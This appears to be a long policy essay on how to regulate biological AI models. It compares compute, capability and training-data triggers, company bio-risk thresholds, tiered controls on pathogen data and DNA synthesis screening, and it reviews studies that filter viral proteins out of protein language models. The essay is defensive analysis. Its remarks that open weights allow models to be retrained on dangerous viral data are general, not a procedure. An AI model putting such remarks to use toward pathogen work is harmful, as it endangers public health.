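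Open weights are a reason to check any potentially dangerous model before release, whatever its training data. Someone can retrain an open language model as well as an open biological one, which is one reason the Center's March 2024 comments covered both. A better reason for treating biological models differently is that few of their developers check them voluntarily, but that reason would disappear if those developers adopted the practices of language-model companies.

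Sandbrink's distinction is a good reason to test design models and language models differently, but it does not show that design models need the stricter trigger. The total risk depends on how many people might try to cause harm, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage would follow. Design models may increase the damage while language models increase the number of people and their chance of success, and Sandbrink did not estimate which effect is larger. He considered terrorism with a designed pathogen unlikely, because few people have the motive and it would still take a lot of skill, time and money. A stricter trigger for design models makes sense if the damage could be so great that even a small probability matters, as the Center's emphasis on pandemics implies.

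Contagion is the strongest reason to treat biology differently from weather or materials science, but it applies to only a small part of biology. A model that designs enzymes for detergent and one that predicts how a virus will evolve may both be trained on biological sequences, but only the second has much to do with pandemics. A language model that helped a novice obtain a known pandemic virus would raise the same concern, yet a trigger based on biological sequence data would miss it. Contagion is therefore a better argument for a trigger based on pandemic-related abilities or data than for one that covers every model trained on biological sequences.

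Some critics think it is too early to regulate biological models. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who wrote a 2014 book on why biological weapons are hard to develop, is quoted in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) as saying that researchers need to understand what the models can do first. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that current models may not contribute substantially to new pandemic pathogens, but reply that scientists can already produce some of the data a dangerous model would need and will soon produce more at lower cost. The objection is a stronger argument against restricting models than against requiring evaluations, since evaluation is one way to get the understanding that Ouagrham-Gormley wants.

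### The burden on universities and small firms

A lower compute threshold could place duties on developers with little money or legal help. Universities produce most of the publicly documented models in Epoch AI's survey. Chan and colleagues cite another analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Halstead adds that it would be hard to get so many developers in so many places to comply, and that some might move abroad to avoid the rules.

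The Center accepts that small developers lack the resources to evaluate models themselves. It proposes that government or outside evaluators supply the expertise and computing power, and that research grants set aside money for evaluation. Developers could also reuse some of the performance tests they already run. For models that need restricted access, the Center suggests commercial hosting platforms, so each laboratory would not have to build its own system.

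Supporters also expect a stricter trigger to cover few models. When Halstead wrote, only three publicly known models had been trained with more than 10^23 operations: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica, which was probably exempt. Typical university laboratories do not develop models this large. Epoch AI puts the cost of a 10^24 run in the high millions of dollars, so a run at 10^23 might cost several hundred thousand. A group with that budget could probably afford some evaluation, although a university that trains on a donated or public computer may not have that money.

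This reply works only for the compute condition. The Center's conditions on claimed capabilities and sensitive data have no minimum size, so they could apply to a doctoral student's model. Those two conditions also fit the argument about pandemics best, so the proposal needs the grants and outside evaluators.

Compute thresholds are also hard to apply to models adapted from existing ones, which make up about a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's survey. If regulators counted the parent model's training compute, a small laboratory adapting ESMC 6B, which is already above 10^23 operations, would have a regulatory duty as soon as it began work. If they did not count it, the laboratory could add sensitive abilities to a large model and stay below the threshold.

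The number of models above the threshold would also change over time. Epoch AI found in early 2024 that the compute used for biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years, although Villalobos and Atanasov, also writing for Epoch AI, later reported a notable slowdown after 2021. The Center wants officials to revise the threshold as the frontier moves and as algorithms and chips improve. Larger frontier models are a reason to raise it, so that it still covers only a few developers, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a dangerous model would then need less compute.

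## The case for judging capability whatever the data

If a language model and a protein model could both help someone start a pandemic, supporters of capability triggers see little reason for the law to treat them differently because one learned from text and the other from amino acids. They want regulators to judge a model by what it can do, and to treat its training data at most as a reason to look more closely. They disagree about whether regulators should still consider training compute.

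### Dropping compute

Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), calls training compute "significantly removed from risk". Compute measures how much arithmetic went into a model, not what the model can do. It is a useful proxy for danger only if ability rises with compute, which Rivera accepts for language models but doubts for biological design tools. For example, AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, was above the revoked American threshold of 10^23 operations, while RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins and may be more hazardous, was several hundred times below it.

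Rivera would replace the compute figure with thresholds for specific abilities. To set them, officials, biologists and developers would first describe specific ways someone might misuse a design tool. They would then work out which abilities the misuse requires, decide how much of each is too much, and build tests to measure them. Rivera would give this job to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute.

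The resulting thresholds would apply to both companies and universities. The Commerce Department could require private developers of potentially dangerous models to report on them and submit them for testing before release. For federally funded projects, the White House science office could require one review before the grant and another before release. No developer would be exempt because of small size, so a university laboratory could face a review that no compute trigger would have required.

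As examples of capabilities of concern, Rivera takes two from the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study of the kind that the 2023 executive order had asked for:

- inferring, from pathogen sequence data, how pathogens cause disease or spread
- predictably generating a new virus that can replicate

Both concern harm on the scale of an epidemic. The National Academies found that existing tools could already design toxins, but expected any resulting harm to stay local. Chan and colleagues also want evaluators to focus on abilities linked to large-scale harm, instead of treating every generated sequence as equally worrying.

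Even these two examples would need more precise wording to serve as legal thresholds. Read literally, the second might cover the genomes that researchers generated with the Evo models for a virus that infects bacteria and is no danger to people. A regulator would have to specify which hosts count, how new the virus must be and how often the model must succeed.

The National Academies give data a role in deciding when to monitor models, through what they call an "if-then" strategy. If researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and disease severity, for example, officials should begin testing whether models can predict or design that severity. If a model then acquires a capability of concern, officials should assess the risk of misuse. The data that would prompt testing are much more specific than the "biological sequence data" in the 2023 order. A large model trained only on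 plant proteins could have met that order's condition but would attract little attention under this strategy.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a poor guide to danger, but they would keep it as an easy way to decide which models to test. They argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that cruder measures should carry lighter duties. A developer whose model passes a compute threshold might have to notify the government, evaluate the model and protect its weights until the evaluation is done. The evaluation results, not the compute figure, should then determine which lasting safeguards the developer needs. If the tests find nothing dangerous, the developer should be free to drop the temporary precautions.

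Heim and Koessler compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments. The agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration and carries out a fuller assessment only if it does.

The filter saves money because capability tests are expensive and most models are unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Cloud providers could also confirm a developer's compute figure, but governments have made little use of this so far. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

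The two approaches can miss different models. If a laboratory trains a small but very capable protein design model with compute below the filter, nobody has to test it. Under Rivera's approach, the laboratory would face a review if someone recognised that the project might produce a capability of concern. If a company trains a very large model with no obvious dangerous use, the filter would require a test, which might reveal an ability that nobody expected. Rivera's approach might never lead to that test. Dropping compute therefore still leaves the need for a first filter, which would rest on a judgement about what a project is likely to produce instead of a number.

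Heim and Koessler make their case mainly for general-purpose models. Before setting a compute threshold for a specialised field, they would ask whether risk rises reliably with compute in that field, and whether the threshold would cover a manageable number of developers. Biology does poorly on both, because it has many developers, there is little research on how biological tools improve with compute, and data quality matters much more than for general-purpose models. Someone could therefore accept the filter for language models and still reject a 10^23 threshold for biological ones.

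A fixed filter also becomes less useful as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^24 in a little over four years at the slower rate, or just over one year at the faster rate. Biological models may improve at a different pace. A capability threshold does not need to be revised as training methods improve, because it refers to the ability itself.

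Compute also has little to do with how people use a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls compute thresholds a useful pre-screen but not a way to govern what happens after training.

### How AI companies word their thresholds

The safety frameworks of leading AI companies already use capability triggers, which describe the abilities that would oblige a company to add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a model with "High" capability. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development.

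Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared three companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons as they stood in July 2026. In paraphrase, they were:

| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Significantly helps more capable groups, such as teams backed by experts, to do the same with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
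| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind | Gives people with low to medium resources uplift that results in severe additional expected harm | None |

None of these thresholds depends on training data or compute, but they are hard to apply. Anterola and colleagues found that the three lower thresholds mean roughly the same thing, but the companies agree only on wording, not on measurement. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower threshold. It added that, on a very literal reading of the upper one, many models already gave significant help, and that it would probably revise the wording.

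OpenAI's threshold has a similar problem. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and objects that it is unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of such people or all of them.

Anterola and colleagues tried to replace this language with a measurable quantity:

risk = N × P × H

Here N is the number of attempted attacks a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the expected number of casualties from a successful attack. To succeed, an attacker must get through several stages, so P is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. If an AI model doubles the chance at one stage, it doubles P. But P remains small as long as any other stage remains very difficult. If an attacker has several ways to complete a stage, counting only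 one of them would underestimate the risk.

The same method produced a proposed minimum threshold for cyberattacks that all companies could share. It did not produce one for biology, because there is almost no record of sophisticated modern attacks to learn from and no adequate test covers every stage. Anterola and colleagues consider this lack of evidence a bigger obstacle than the differences in wording.

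### Thresholds about novices and models that give no advice

The companies' lower thresholds, which are about helping novices, suit a chatbot. A protein model gives no advice, so on its own it would probably never meet such a threshold, even if it gave a trained biologist a dangerous new ability.

OpenAI's upper threshold fits better because it includes helping an expert develop a new threat. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* raises concerns about both people with minimal expertise and highly skilled actors. But Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI had not yet put the upper threshold into practice in its published evaluations. A regulator that copied these frameworks would therefore have a lower threshold that a protein model could hardly reach and an upper one that nobody had shown how to test.

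The formula could in principle cover both kinds of model, since either could raise the chance of success. Anterola and colleagues expect language models to help mainly with information and planning, and design tools to help with altering the biological agent. But their provisional version of the lower threshold counts only uplift at the stages they consider bottlenecks, and design is not one of them. A model that produced better designs but made no other stage easier would probably not reach that threshold.

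A simpler solution is to define the threshold by what the model produces. *RFI Response* (Batalis and Venkatram, 2024), comments to NIST from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes between whether a model can do a task and whether that ability is useful to a malicious person. For a design tool, testers could first measure how accurate and feasible its outputs are, then study which users can exploit them. The National Academies' two capabilities concern the first question. They don't mention a user, so they could apply equally to a protein model, a DNA model or a language model that operates either one.

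Specialists disagree about how much tests of uplift can add for design tools. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thought uplift trials unsuitable for a biological model on its own, while Rivera wants tests of whether a design tool could enable a non-expert to design something hazardous. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for users with different levels of expertise. A regulator could then set separate thresholds for trained biologists and novices, and a design model might reach the first without coming near the second.

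A threshold based on outputs has to be narrow, because a rule that covered every model able to produce a harmful design would cover nearly every model. Batalis and Venkatram point out that the physics of protein stability is the same for a medicine and a toxin, so any model that can stabilise one can stabilise the other. A low score on a test of harmful designs may also be misleading, because the model might be bad at design in general.

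### Acting before training and without good tests

The main objection to capability triggers is that nobody can measure a model's abilities before training has produced them, or without good tests. Rivera admits that few suitable tests exist for biological design tools. Heim and Koessler add that forecasts of capability are still unreliable and that regulators may lack the expertise to check a developer's results. A test after training may also come too late if someone has already stolen the weights.

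The timing problem is smaller than it looks, because many duties don't need to begin before training. A regulator that wants to restrict dangerous open models needs test results only before release. For earlier precautions, Rivera relies on grant review, where researchers have to explain what they intend to build. Reviewers could require a risk management plan that covers cybersecurity before work starts. This would not help with privately funded projects or with abilities the researchers did not foresee. The National Academies' monitoring of datasets could fill part of the gap if officials know the data exist.

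The lack of good tests is a more serious problem. One response is to treat a model as dangerous when its developer cannot rule out that it is. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High biological capability without definitive evidence, and Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4. In 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity when it announced that it could not rule out critical capabilities.

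A few wealthy companies can afford this caution, but if it became a rule for biological models, the trigger could end up covering most of them, because many developers couldn't rule out a dangerous capability without good tests. The rule would then in effect be a data trigger with no minimum size. If regulators instead had to prove that a model was dangerous, the trigger would cover almost none. Until better tests exist, who has the burden of proof may matter more than where the threshold is set.

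*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, which would put more of the burden on developers. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on a threshold while designing the test, so that nobody can dispute it after seeing the results. Anthropic's framework did not meet this standard in July 2026 because it no longer specified in advance which results would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

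Narrow definitions would also reduce the burden on developers. The developer of a model for detergent enzymes might struggle to prove that the model could never design anything harmful. Showing that it cannot infer how pathogens spread would be much easier, partly because the developer could point to what was in the training data.

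## The case for controlling hazardous data or DNA synthesis instead

A trigger that covers a whole class of models puts duties on many developers to reach a few. Some biosecurity researchers would instead restrict access to a small amount of dangerous data, so that few people could train a dangerous model. Many protein designers would apply controls later, when someone orders the DNA to make a design.

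### Biosecurity data levels

In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for the new field of genetic engineering. At a conference for the meeting's 50th anniversary, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, starts from that endorsement. Its twelve authors include Doni Bloomfield of Fordham University's law school and Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

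*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with several of the same authors, sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could be expected to learn from them. These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | Data covered | Condition for access | Main safeguards |
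|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | None | None required |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
| 2 | Traits such as host range and stability, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity | As above, plus hardware keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
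| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of the intended use | As above, plus a secure research environment |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse than known natural strains | Screening in advance | As above, with closer monitoring |

In a secure research environment, approved scientists bring their code to the data and can take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. Training a large AI model there would need much more computing power than these environments usually offer.

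The proposal would still regulate a few models. The rules for a secure environment could require safety tests before a model leaves it, and Bloomfield and colleagues would bar scientists from exporting the raw weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. These restrictions would apply to a small model trained on such data but not to a very large one trained on ordinary proteins.

Level 0 would contain the vast majority of biological data, although the paper gives no percentage. The rules would apply only to newly created data, so everything already in public databases would stay open. Level 1 is still broader than descriptions of a narrow band suggest, because it would include new sequences from plant viruses that cannot infect people, but its controls are fairly light.

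The main reason to control data is that they are harder to get than a model's other ingredients. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that computing power and programming tools are widely available, whereas producing biological data takes money and expertise. They add that data controls could make open weights safer. Because the data were public, scientists were able to retrain the open Evo model on viruses its developers had left out. If the most dangerous data were hard to get, a developer could release weights with less fear of what others might add. Both arguments assume that a model's abilities depend closely on its training data, which early experiments support but do not settle.

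Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to run the system, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, with a right of appeal. The rules would bind private companies as well as researchers with government grants.

The companion paper criticises earlier research rules for asking scientists vague questions, such as whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, but its own draft definitions use the same phrase. The board would have to replace those definitions with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities before a laboratory could apply them consistently. For now, developers have no official list. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu says some developers make their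 best guess and leave out viral data voluntarily.

### Pannu's testimony to Congress

On 17 December 2025, two months before the *Science* article appeared, Pannu asked a House subcommittee for data controls as part of a wider plan. The testimony, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025), recommended giving NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation authority to define "the narrow subset of biological AI models that pose societal risks". The center would list the capabilities of concern, review the list at least every six months and develop tests for use before both development and release.

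Test results would then determine the precautions. For instance, the developer of a model that could design many kinds of working viruses might have to keep its code or weights private. Pannu said that only a narrow set of advanced biological models currently warranted oversight, and did not ask for a compute threshold.

Pannu wanted the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to write a framework for access limits and security controls that would cover only a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data. Pannu compared this to medical privacy, where scientists already accept that they cannot freely download patients' genetic data or health records. In the testimony, Pannu also asked for a law on gene synthesis and for biosafety rules that account for organisms designed with AI.

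For models, this is essentially a capability trigger, with the same weakness as other capability triggers. Pannu acknowledged that experts had no comprehensive shared view of which capabilities were dangerous or how to test for them. An agency with the authority to decide could revise the definition faster than Congress could amend a law, but it would still have to settle both questions. Data controls could start sooner because officials can classify a dataset without testing any model.

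### Objections to data controls

Much of the relevant data is already public. Rivera notes in the EBRC white paper that developers trained many leading biological design tools on open databases, including GenBank and the Protein Data Bank. Rules for new data cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, and they would not have prevented the retraining of Evo. They could only stop future models from learning what today's public data do not reveal. Such rules would help a great deal if the most dangerous abilities depend on experiments that nobody has done yet, but very little if models can gain those abilities from existing sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise their levels in the latter case.

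Access limits may also favour rich institutions. Rivera expects well-funded or established researchers to get around the limits by producing their own datasets or winning privileged access. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress pay to build a shared secure environment, with user fees to support its running costs. This would help small American laboratories, but they could still face delays. At the National Institutes of Health, committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide on a request.

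Rivera points out that data linking a virus's genome to the severity of its disease could help someone make a worse pathogen, but scientists also need the same data to develop vaccines and treatments. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the data restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing does the most good. But data released during an outbreak would remain public after it ended. The exemption would also come too late for vaccine developers preparing before an outbreak, so the system would have to give them quick access in ordinary times too.

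These objections are reasons to keep the restricted band small and to treat the benefit as a delay in the spread of dangerous abilities, but they don't justify a trigger on every biological model. Rivera raises most of them but still supports tiered controls on the most sensitive data.

### A check at DNA synthesis

Many scientists who build protein models would rather strengthen controls on turning computer designs into physical molecules. In March 2024, members of RosettaCommons, a network of protein-modelling laboratories, and the Institute for Protein Design led the launch of the Responsible AI x Bio initiative. According to Rivera, its statement of values contained ten commitments and had 186 signatories by April 2025.

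Pannu told Congress that more than 150 of the signatories had promised to buy synthetic genes only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. They also committed to safety evaluations and risk mitigation, so the statement did not treat synthesis screening as a complete substitute for checking models.

Rivera reports that several protein designers made a stronger argument at a follow-up workshop in January 2025. They said that a model's output is not itself a hazard and can become one only when somebody makes it, and that finding the few designs that work usually takes extensive laboratory testing. Developers of these tools also tend to regard strict controls on models or data as excessive for risks they consider small and poorly defined.

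Checking DNA orders has a practical advantage over any trigger, because the supplier does not need to know whether a design came from a protein model, a language model or a biologist working without AI. The check still works after a developer has released a model's weights.

Rivera agrees that a design must become physical before it can hurt anyone, but doubts that laboratory testing will remain such an obstacle. Better models will produce more reliable designs, so a user will have to make fewer of them to find one that works. Many of Biohub's small designed proteins attached to their targets, which is some evidence for this. Attaching to a target is far simpler than making a functioning virus, though, so the workshop's argument may hold for longer where the potential harm is greatest. Rivera also thinks it is safer to notice a threat while it is still a design than to rely on catching it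 at one of the last steps.

### American screening rules

The United States has moved further on synthesis than on models. The White House's November 2026 policy on DNA and RNA orders by federally funded researchers replaced a 2024 framework under which suppliers vouched for their own compliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes the new system in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

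Certified suppliers must screen orders with a tool that NIST has verified, check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must normally block any job that a verified tool has not authorised. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both suppliers and screening tools. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

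According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* news story, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. He was less sure that NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding.

The policy also doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, who can still buy from uncertified suppliers. NTI expects that suppliers with both covered and private customers may screen everyone, but those that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could change the policy without asking Congress.

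Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill with wider coverage on 29 January 2026. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, it would apply to every supplier selling to American customers and would set up audits and adversarial tests. The bill also includes a 90-day White House assessment that extends beyond synthesis, which Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) welcome in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* as a first step towards clearer oversight of biological risks.

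The bill's supporters include companies it would regulate. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, along with the EBRC. A universal rule would help firms that already screen, because competitors could no longer save money by skipping screening. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping in an *Open Letter* published by GEN (2026). The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Agreement is probably easier on DNA synthesis screening than on model triggers because most of the new duties would fall on DNA makers rather than AI developers.

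S. 3741 was still pending in November. NTI wants legislators to merge it with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that an American law might also lead foreign companies to adopt screening to keep access to the American market, and describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal for 2030 of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, but even this could still leave some suppliers that don't. Screening can also miss dangerous orders, and some dangerous work doesn't depend on an order that a supplier could check.

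For these reasons, even strong supporters of screening rarely want to rely on it alone. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls it critical but also wants other layers, including managed access. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks. If screening reached nearly every supplier, the case for a broad trigger on biological models would be weaker, because a dangerous design would be harder to turn into a pathogen. At its present coverage, screening is a better reason to narrow such a trigger than to abandon all checks on models.

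### Chemistry, materials and weather

The Biosecurity Data Levels cover only viruses, so data on chemistry, materials and weather would remain unrestricted. Officials could extend the approach to chemistry if they could identify a similarly narrow band of dangerous data. Rivera mentions one candidate that people have discussed, data on the toxicity of small molecules. But drug developers need this data to avoid harming patients, so restricting it would conflict with medical research at least as much as restricting virus data does.

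Before restricting data on materials, someone would have to say which measurements of crystals are dangerous and why. Weather records are an even less likely candidate for restriction, because forecasters depend on sharing them across borders and no part of them is obviously hazardous.

A check on physical production is also harder to copy in other fields. DNA synthesis is an unusually good checkpoint because the customer sends the supplier the sequence, which the supplier can compare with a list of hazardous sequences before making anything. A chemist more often buys ingredients and makes the molecule in the laboratory, so no single supplier sees the finished design. Governments can control the sale of particular chemicals, but only if they know in advance which ones matter. New materials have the same problem, since a laboratory can make many different crystals from the same elements. The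 protein designers' argument still applies in principle, because chemical and materials designs also have to be made before they can do harm, but neither field has an equally convenient place for the check.

The argument for controlling DNA synthesis does not apply to weather models, because people can act on a forecast without manufacturing anything. If a weather model ever posed a serious danger, a government would have to control the model, its data or access to its forecasts.

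## Does training data decide what a model can do?

A trigger based on training data makes sense only if the data help determine whether a model is dangerous. The most direct test so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, working with the University of Oxford and others. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares protein models trained with and without viral proteins.

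### Protein models trained without viruses

The researchers trained 23 models from scratch, all with the design of ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some models learned from a full set of almost 50 million protein sequences. For the others, the researchers first removed one of four groups from the set:

| Proteins left out | Share of all sequences |
|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms | 4.77% |
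| All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |

Every model was trained on about 315 billion tokens, so two models of the same size used the same amount of compute and differed only in their training data. The largest used about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP (estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens), about one-eighteenth of the revoked US threshold for biological models.

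Maiwald and colleagues gave the models three tasks. The first was the one they had trained on, filling in hidden amino acids. The score is the loss, or prediction error, in units called nats:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the correct amino acid)

The second task was to predict the effects of mutations. The researchers used 217 experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins, in which biologists had measured how many different mutations change a protein. They compared the model's ranking of the mutations with the laboratory's ranking. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The third task was to predict which amino acids at least 24 positions apart in the chain touch each other in the folded protein. Here the score is the percentage of the model's most confident predictions that are correct.

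Leaving out all viral proteins changed the scores on viral proteins as follows:

| Model size (parameters) | Rise in loss (nats) | Change in mutation score | Change in contact score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | no material loss |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | no material loss |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 |
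| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 |

A rise of 0.173 nats means the model typically gave the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower. The changes in mutation score can be distinguished from chance in the two larger models but not in the three smaller ones.

Filtering hardly changed performance on non-viral proteins. The loss changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size, and the mutation score by less than 0.009. On the contact task, the two largest models scored 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher after filtering.

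Making a model larger helped much more with viral proteins if it had seen some in training, so the damage from filtering grew with size. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's mutation score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by 0.071, or about 36% as much. That percentage could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. On non-viral proteins, the filtered model improved 99% as much as the unfiltered one.

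The gap in loss was also still widening when training ended. Maiwald and colleagues stopped after 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2, and expect that longer training would have increased the effect.

### Which viruses the models lost

Most of the increase in prediction error was on proteins from viruses that infect humans. In the 650-million-parameter model, human-infecting virus families that are not on government control lists accounted for about 82% of the total increase. Error on these proteins rose by 0.361 nats, which corresponds to the model giving the correct amino acid a probability about 30% lower. The increase was 0.027 nats for viruses that infect other eukaryotes and 0.029 nats for a combined group of bacterial and unclassified viruses.

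Retroviruses, which include HIV, explain much of this pattern. Among viral families with enough test sequences to compare, they accounted for about 78% of the rise in the largest model. The unfiltered models were better at retroviruses than at any other viral family, so performance on retroviruses had the most room to fall.

The effect was much smaller for the viruses that most worry governments. The rise was 0.070 nats for human-infecting viruses on American or international control lists and 0.008 for influenza A, which the researchers counted separately. ESM-2 models are poor at viral proteins compared with other protein models, and filtering cannot remove an ability that a model would not have gained from the unfiltered data. A model that was better at the listed viruses might lose more, but this experiment cannot show that.

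None of the three tasks measures the ability to cause harm either. Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet converts such scores into biological risk for this kind of model. They also used only one design and trained one model for each combination of size and dataset. The results are good evidence that viral data affect what a protein model learns about viruses, but weaker evidence about how much they affect the danger it poses.

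A narrow filter had most of the effect of a much broader one. In the 650-million-parameter model, leaving out only the viral families that infect humans raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. Leaving out every viral protein and its close relatives raised it by 0.161 nats, but removed 42 times as many sequences. A legal trigger could probably refer to a small set of data and still capture much of the broader filter's effect, though retroviruses strongly influence both figures.

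According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), filtering gave selective protection, but the protection did not last once a model's weights were open. Some developers have cited filtering as a reason they could safely release weights. A regulator should be wary of exempting an open model from a trigger only because its training data was filtered.

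### ESM3-open, Evo and Evo 2

Developers had already reported similar effects in their own models. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes et al. (2025) report removing 10.6 million sequences from the training data of ESM3-open, the 1.4-billion-parameter version of ESM3 that EvolutionaryScale released with open weights. The removed sequences resembled either proteins unique to viruses or proteins from organisms on the American government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

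They then compared ESM3-open with an unfiltered model trained with the same compute. On mutations in viral proteins, ESM3-open scored 0.17 and the unfiltered model scored 0.28. A simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another does about as well as ESM3-open, though it contains no information about any particular protein family. On other proteins, the two models scored almost the same, at 0.45 and 0.46. The 0.11 drop on viral proteins lies between the losses that the AI Security Institute later measured at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. This is some evidence that the Institute's result was not peculiar to ESM-2, although the two teams used different training data and filters.

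Filtering reduced the accuracy of ESM3-open's predictions of viral protein structures much less, from 0.60 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the same data can therefore eliminate nearly all of a model's ability on one task but reduce it only slightly on another.

Hayes et al. also removed about 14% of the keywords that users can enter to describe a protein's function, including terms associated with viruses and toxins. This safeguard differs from filtering the sequences because it limits what users can ask for.

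Evo 2 shows a similar pattern in DNA, but without a comparison model. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues excluded the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, a much wider group than human viruses, from the training data. The model was poor at predicting the DNA of these viruses, and its scores for mutations in human virus proteins did not correlate with how well the mutated proteins worked. It was competitive with leading protein models on bacterial and human proteins, and it predicted the effects of mutations in noncoding RNA better than earlier models did.

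*The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 commentary, concludes from these results that the make-up of a dataset affects what a model can do. This is probably right, but Evo 2 is weaker evidence for it than the other two studies. Brixi and colleagues did not report results for an otherwise identical model trained with the viruses that Evo 2's training data left out, so nobody knows how good Evo 2 would have been at them. It might have done poorly on them anyway, since viral proteins were harder than other proteins even for the unfiltered version of ESM3-open.

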